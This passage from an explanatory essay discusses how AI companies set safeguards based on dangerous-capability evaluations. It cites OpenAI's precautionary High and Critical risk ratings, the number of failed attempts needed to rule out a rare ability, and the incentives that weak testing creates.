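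Witkin's criticism therefore casts much more doubt on any particular horizon than on the trend. It makes METR's figure weak evidence about whether a model can do a 16-hour task, but it gives less reason to doubt that models have improved quickly at this type of work.

### Safety rules that depend on ruling abilities out

If AI companies added their promised safeguards only after a test proved that a model had crossed a capability threshold, weak testing would let them delay. A company that used a poor harness or a small budget would find fewer dangerous abilities and so have fewer obligations.

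OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a risk level without proof that it had. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. That August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the level above High. On September 1, it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted.

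Ruling out a dangerous ability takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success. For 0.1%, the tester needs nearly 3,000. Epoch's first run on the Erdős problems had a limit of $300 per attempt, and at that price the larger test could cost almost $900,000. The result would apply only to one task with one harness, and an attacker might use a better harness. Tests of whether a model can help people do laboratory work would be even harder to repeat, because each attempt needs a person and a laboratory.

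If a company must add safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous ability, it has a reason to test thoroughly, because that is the only way it can avoid the safeguards. But no amount of testing can rule out an ability completely, so someone still has to decide how much is enough. A company that is too cautious will restrict useful models that were never dangerous. Karnofsky describes the opposite danger, that by the time people understand a risk well, it may already be too high. The problem extends beyond dangerous abilities, since METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was also too imprecise to settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

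The dates of these announcements are also poor evidence of capability jumps, because some ratings are precautionary. OpenAI rated its models High in cybersecurity as a precaution, then Critical about seven months later on a firmer judgement. Their ability could have risen steadily throughout.
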